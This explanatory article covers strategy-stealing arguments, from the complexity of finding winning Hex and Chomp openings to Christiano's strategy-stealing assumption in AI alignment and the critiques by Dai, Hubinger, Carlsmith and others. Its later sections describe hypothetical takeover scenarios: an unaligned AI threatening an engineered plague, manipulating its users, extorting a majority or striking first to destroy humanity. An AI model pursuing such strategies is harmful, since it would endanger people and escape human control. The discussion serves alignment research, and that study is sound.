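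Anyone who finds that opening learns who wins Q. Suppose Blue wins Q when Red moves first. The first player claims b, and the second player must claim r to avoid losing at once. The first player makes a spare move anywhere, then answers every move in either copy with Blue's winning strategy for Q, which wins both copies for Blue. No other opening works, because the second player could take b and use the same strategy.

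Now suppose Red wins Q when moving first. Then the first player loses by claiming b, because the second player again claims r. The first player can then move in only one of the copies, so the second player moves first as Red in the other and wins there.

So b is the winning opening exactly when Blue wins Q. A program that could efficiently find a winning opening in every such game could also efficiently decide who wins from any Hex position, a problem that Reisch proved is PSPACE-complete.

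With only one copy, the construction would fail for positions in which whoever moves next wins. The first player could claim either r or b, let the second player take the other, and then move first in Q on the chosen side. Both openings would win, so you couldn't tell from the program's choice who wins Q with Red to move.

Bodwin and Grossman prove a similar theorem for a class of games that includes Chomp. In these games, each move removes an item and everything ranked below it, and a player with nothing left to take loses. Daniel Grier proved in 2013 that deciding who wins such a game is PSPACE-complete. Bodwin and Grossman add an item ranked below all the others, so that every move removes it.

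Taking only the new item leaves the original game with the opponent to move. If the original game is a win for the second player, this is the only winning opening. If it is a win for the first player, taking only the new item loses. So anyone who finds a winning opening also learns who wins the original game.

### The empty board

These theorems concern whole classes of games, and a hard class can contain easy games. In the finite Ramsey game where players claim lines between points, all opening moves are equivalent by symmetry, so if the first player can win, every opening move is a winning one. *The square achievement game on n × n boards* (2026) gives a complete winning rule for a Maker-Maker game in which the first player to claim the corners of a square wins. The rule works on every board from 17×17 up, and the proof extends play checked on a 23×23 board to the other sizes.

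Nobody has found an efficient method for finding a winning opening on an empty Hex board, or shown that the problem is hard. Henderson and Hayward wrote that the search for such a method had gone on for roughly 60 years without success, and Casco and colleagues reported no general strategy in 2026. Bodwin and Grossman pose the same question for Chomp, where the input is only the dimensions of the bar.

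The usual way of proving hardness is unlikely to settle it. Reisch could encode other problems in the arrangement of stones, but there is only one empty board of each size. According to Bodwin and Grossman, a proof that a problem with so few inputs is PSPACE-complete would imply either that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, or that NP and PSPACE are different classes. Either result would be a major breakthrough.

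Bodwin and Grossman also ask whether each Hex board has a polynomial-size circuit that plays it perfectly. Such circuits could exist even if finding them is hard.

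## Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption about AI

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their makers and users intend. He applied a related idea to a contest between unequal sides, whereas the two players in Hex have equal means. Suppose an unaligned AI, with goals that humans don't share, controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. If humans can do whatever the AI does, they might expect to end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. The argument relies on a theorem that Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, proved in 2017.

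### A majority that copies the minority

Taylor's theorem is about symmetric unit-sum games, in which all the players choose their actions at the same time and then receive shares of a prize. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The rules treat every player alike, so if two players exchange actions, they also exchange shares. The shares may depend on some fact about the world that no player knows.

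A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. By the theorem, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k−1)/k. The coalition must know the other players' policy, which is the rule, possibly involving chance, by which they choose their actions.

To prove this, suppose there are m players outside the coalition. They make up at most 1/k of all the players, so the coalition has enough members to form k−1 groups of m, perhaps with a few left over. Each group follows the outsiders' policy and makes its own random choices. Counting the outsiders, k groups of equal size follow the same policy, so by symmetry they have the same expected share. These shares cannot add up to more than one, so the outsiders expect at most 1/k, and the coalition gets the rest. For example, when k = 100, a coalition of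 99% of the players can expect to get 99% of the prize.

Stuart Armstrong found a game in which a majority can do no better than this guarantee. Five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the prize equally. (In Armstrong's version the losers pay the winners, which is equivalent after rescaling.) Suppose two players team up, one choosing red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, the pair's red player takes the whole prize. If the three split two to one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, so each side gets half. The three players are 60% of the group but can secure only 50% of the prize. The theorem guarantees them exactly that share, because 60% is between one-half and two-thirds.

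The three players can form one copy of the pair, but the remaining player contributes nothing. Leftover players matter less when the minority is small. For example, a coalition with 98.5% of the players can form 65 groups as large as the minority and secure 65/66 of the prize, or about 98.48%.

In other games, a majority can get much more than its proportional share. For example, if the prize goes to everyone who picked the most popular of 1,000 options, a majority can pick an option at random and have all its members choose it. Each outsider then has one chance in 1,000 of guessing right.

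### What Christiano assumes

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) named the premise needed to apply Taylor's result to AI. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Christiano includes this condition because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

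Money is the clearest example in support of the assumption, because an aligned AI can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and pay the profits into a different bank account. Most other ways of gathering resources seem to work like this too. Some strategies, such as preferring to work with people who share your values, depend on how many of those people there are. A majority can copy these strategies from a minority, but not vice versa.

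*The strategy-stealing assumption* also gives a reason to focus on who holds influence. Christiano expects powerful groups eventually to reach efficient outcomes, where no alternative would suit all of them better. Long-run possibilities depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can affect yet. Colonising space a few decades sooner would gain little, since astronomical events take place over billions of years. So, apart from causing extinction, people today mainly affect how much weight different preferences will have.

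Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption and concludes that it "isn't really true", but considers it a good enough approximation to work with. The assumption also makes alignment researchers' task easier, because they don't have to build an AI that already knows what humans ultimately value, as long as it can gather influence for humans as effectively as an unaligned AI gathers it for itself.

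### How this differs from Nash's proof

Nash's and Christiano's arguments have little in common except that both start from symmetry. If two sides have the same options, any good strategy available to one is also available to the other.

The first player in Hex benefits from an extra stone, but Taylor's players all act at once, so nobody gains by moving first. The majority has an advantage because it can form many groups, while the minority can form only one. If the two sides were equal in size, copying would guarantee each only half.

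In Nash's proof, Blue's winning strategy turns out not to exist, so Red never copies a real one. The unaligned AI in Christiano's argument might have an effective strategy, which humans would then have to match. The rules of Hex let Red place a stone wherever the stolen strategy requires, but nothing guarantees that humans can carry out an AI's plan.

Nash proves that one player can force a win, while Taylor's theorem gives the majority an expected share in proportion to its size. In a contest where one group takes everything, an expected share of 99% could mean a 1% chance of getting nothing.

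Nash's proof also needs exact symmetry. But approximate symmetry may be enough for Christiano's argument, because a small disadvantage might reduce humans' share only slightly, though Taylor's theorem doesn't prove this.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures and considers the difficulty of alignment the most important. Suppose every sufficiently capable AI wanted to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one would be an excellent strategy for somebody who wanted paperclips, but it wouldn't work for people with other goals. Methods for aligning AI are still imperfect in 2026, so this possibility remains open. Institutions could cause a similar problem if organisations that pursue easily measured goals outcompete the rest, but Christiano thinks institutions are much worse than humans at defending their own interests.

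Several failures of the assumption come from human vulnerability. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, or destroy ecosystems that humans need. An aligned AI has to keep humans alive, both because they want to live and because it may need them to find out what else they want. The unaligned AI is also vulnerable because it depends on complex infrastructure, and it is unclear which side is more exposed.

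An attacker could also change people's minds instead of killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, anyone who can manipulate Paul can redirect the AI. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but many would refuse to live that way. Even without powerful AI, a simple ideology might be easier to spread than subtle values, and people with subtle values couldn't copy that advantage. Values also drift over the generations, which would have frustrated a 16th-century noble with firm wishes for the future. Christiano worries less about this drift because later generations may well be wiser.

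Bargaining could favour a minority that makes threats. Suppose 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The majority cannot usefully make the same threat, since it has 99% to lose and only 1% to gain. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is but can imagine it being "a big deal". Reckless agents might also gain from risks that cautious ones won't take. This worries him less, because he thinks someone who wants to cause extinction is more likely to do so than someone who is careless.

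Taylor's proof requires the majority to form groups that are each as effective as the minority. AIs with explicit goals might easily agree on a compromise goal and pursue it together. Humans who want to decide later how to use their resources would need a way to govern them until then. Christiano suggests they could divide the gains fairly, let members vote to block certain uses, or hold a lottery for control and bargain about the outcome before the draw. These methods work best among people who trust one another.

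Humans also care about many things besides the distant future. If the AI spends all of its 1% on long-run influence and humans spend only a tenth of their 99%, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly reverse by measures such as taxing savers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, found this "too glib", since even a one-time loss could wipe out much of the future's value.

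The last item on the list is that many civilisations like ours may exist inside simulations. Christiano doesn't think this obviously breaks the assumption. Humans also don't have to rely on copying, because a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm.

### Can an AI that defers to its user keep up?

Christiano wants AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they defer to their users and accept correction. Dai argued that this conflicts with matching an unaligned AI, because users make mistakes and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that plans freely. Some strategies may also be too complex for the user to understand, let alone steal.

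Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You might know that your opponent is getting better positions, but you can only fix this by handing every decision to an AI of your own that plays directly to win. That AI would no longer follow your ideas about how to play.

Christiano replied that a user's request to a deferential AI would be closer to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" than to "Start a car company", and that the AI would draw on everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful. Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described much narrower requests, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that the AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it could compete.

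Christiano answered that he meant the preferences users would have on reflection, rather than those they would state if asked. This allows the AI to gather resources whose value the user doesn't recognise. But the AI must then judge correctly what the user would want on reflection, and the user may be unable to check that judgment. Christiano's reply therefore makes the assumption depend even more on successful alignment. Another commenter, Issa Rice, tried to clarify the disagreement by listing six senses in which preferences can be short-term or long-term.

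Dai also disliked the name, because "stealing" suggests that the aligned AI watches its rival and copies it. He proposed "strategy matching" instead. Christiano replied that strategy stealing doesn't usually involve actual stealing, only the use of a hypothetical strategy that the second player could have used. Dai hadn't known that the term came from game theory. He also objected to "assumption", because researchers were treating it as something to make true. Christiano had meant a premise for use in other arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

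### Critics and a redefinition

In a 2021 post, a researcher mentored by Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, compared Christiano's argument with the strategy-stealing argument in game theory and found that the conditions don't hold. The contest is not a two-player game with turns, and Taylor's theorem requires a large enough coalition that already knows its opponents' policies. The researcher called it "basically impossible" in practice to make the assumption true, but still found the idea useful for thinking about contests that come down to a single resource, where everyone already knows a good strategy and doesn't have to steal one.

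One commenter praised Christiano's list of ways the assumption fails but, unlike Christiano, concluded from it that the assumption is "more-or-less totally false". Christiano also says the assumption isn't strictly true, so they disagree mainly about how large the errors are, and neither offers a way to measure them.

Other critics focus on surprise attacks. One argued that attackers currently have such an advantage that a group with even 0.25% of the world's resources would have a high chance of destroying humanity. If the AI's best strategy is a single strike that nobody can block, the matching human strategy is to destroy the AI first, which requires knowing that it is a threat. A defender of the assumption pointed out that strategy stealing means only that an equally good strategy exists, not that humans should wait and copy each move. But this doesn't help humans who discover the AI's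 plan only when it strikes. This problem doesn't arise in Taylor's theorem, where everyone acts at once.

Hubinger had proposed a different definition in December 2020, which applies to a method of training AI rather than to a contest between groups. A method satisfies this definition if it works equally well for different goals.

To measure this, one could in principle rank all possible policies by how well they serve some goal, with simpler policies counting for more, and pick one at random from the top fraction q. If q is set so that the random pick does as well as the trained AI, the AI's optimisation power for that goal is −log₂ q bits. An AI that matches a random pick from the top 1/1,024 has 10 bits, and one that matches a pick from roughly the top millionth has 20. Hubinger calls a training method compatible with strategy stealing if this number varies little across the goals that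 people might want to give the AI.

Suppose an AI sincerely tries to do whatever Google's chief executive asks, but has 20 bits of optimisation power for making money and only 5 for improving the world. The chief executive might give it increasing control because it is so profitable, or because rival companies use similar systems. Goals that are easy to measure would then get resources at the expense of the others. This can happen even without a competing unaligned AI, so Hubinger's definition covers cases that Christiano's leaves out. But humans might still lose a contest with an unaligned AI even if their own AI met Hubinger's definition, since a method that serves all human goals equally well might serve them all badly.

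### Values that only consume and expand

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a July 2025 talk that some values could have a competitive advantage even if alignment were solved. His main example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

A paperclip maximiser wants to turn galaxies into paperclips, so it has a reason not to waste them. If it and a human civilisation were both burning resources in a race to expand, both would gain by agreeing to slow down. A locust, for which burning resources is part of the goal, would gain nothing from such an agreement and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Humans could copy its strategy only by destroying the resources they hoped to use.

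Carlsmith concedes that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose whichever rival most undermines the assumption. Locust-like agents matter only if somebody builds them or competition produces them. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on such agents, but worries that anyone powerful enough to enforce the limits could become a tyrant.

One reply is that locusts couldn't take much from anyone else, because defence has the advantage in space. A commenter on the talk put the chance of this at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues the case in detail in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), by imagining a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away.

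An attacker could fire enormously powerful lasers, but would be aiming at where targets were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker could predict the positions of stars over that time, but not those of habitats that keep changing course. Projectiles travelling near the speed of light could steer towards such habitats, but a defender who saw them launched at 90% of the speed of light would have more than 250,000 years of warning. The defender could then use lasers to push the projectiles slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion ships would have to slow down on arrival, which would make them visible for thousands of years.

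Millidge allows for exceptions, since an attacker might hate its enemy enough to accept a loss, and a young civilisation still clustered around its stars would be easy to destroy. The commenter who gave the 80% figure also thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that advanced agents could trigger something like vacuum decay, a change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything it reached, so spreading out would be no defence.

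Even a strong advantage for defenders would protect only galaxies that somebody has already settled. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who retold Millidge's analysis in June 2026, concludes that whoever reaches a galaxy first will probably keep it. The initial race therefore matters more, and a locust willing to burn everything for extra speed could have an advantage in it.

Defenders also have to survive long enough to spread out. Wiblin notes that humans still live on a single planet whose orbit is predictable billions of years ahead. A contest with an unaligned AI would probably begin there, without millions of light years of distance to protect either side.
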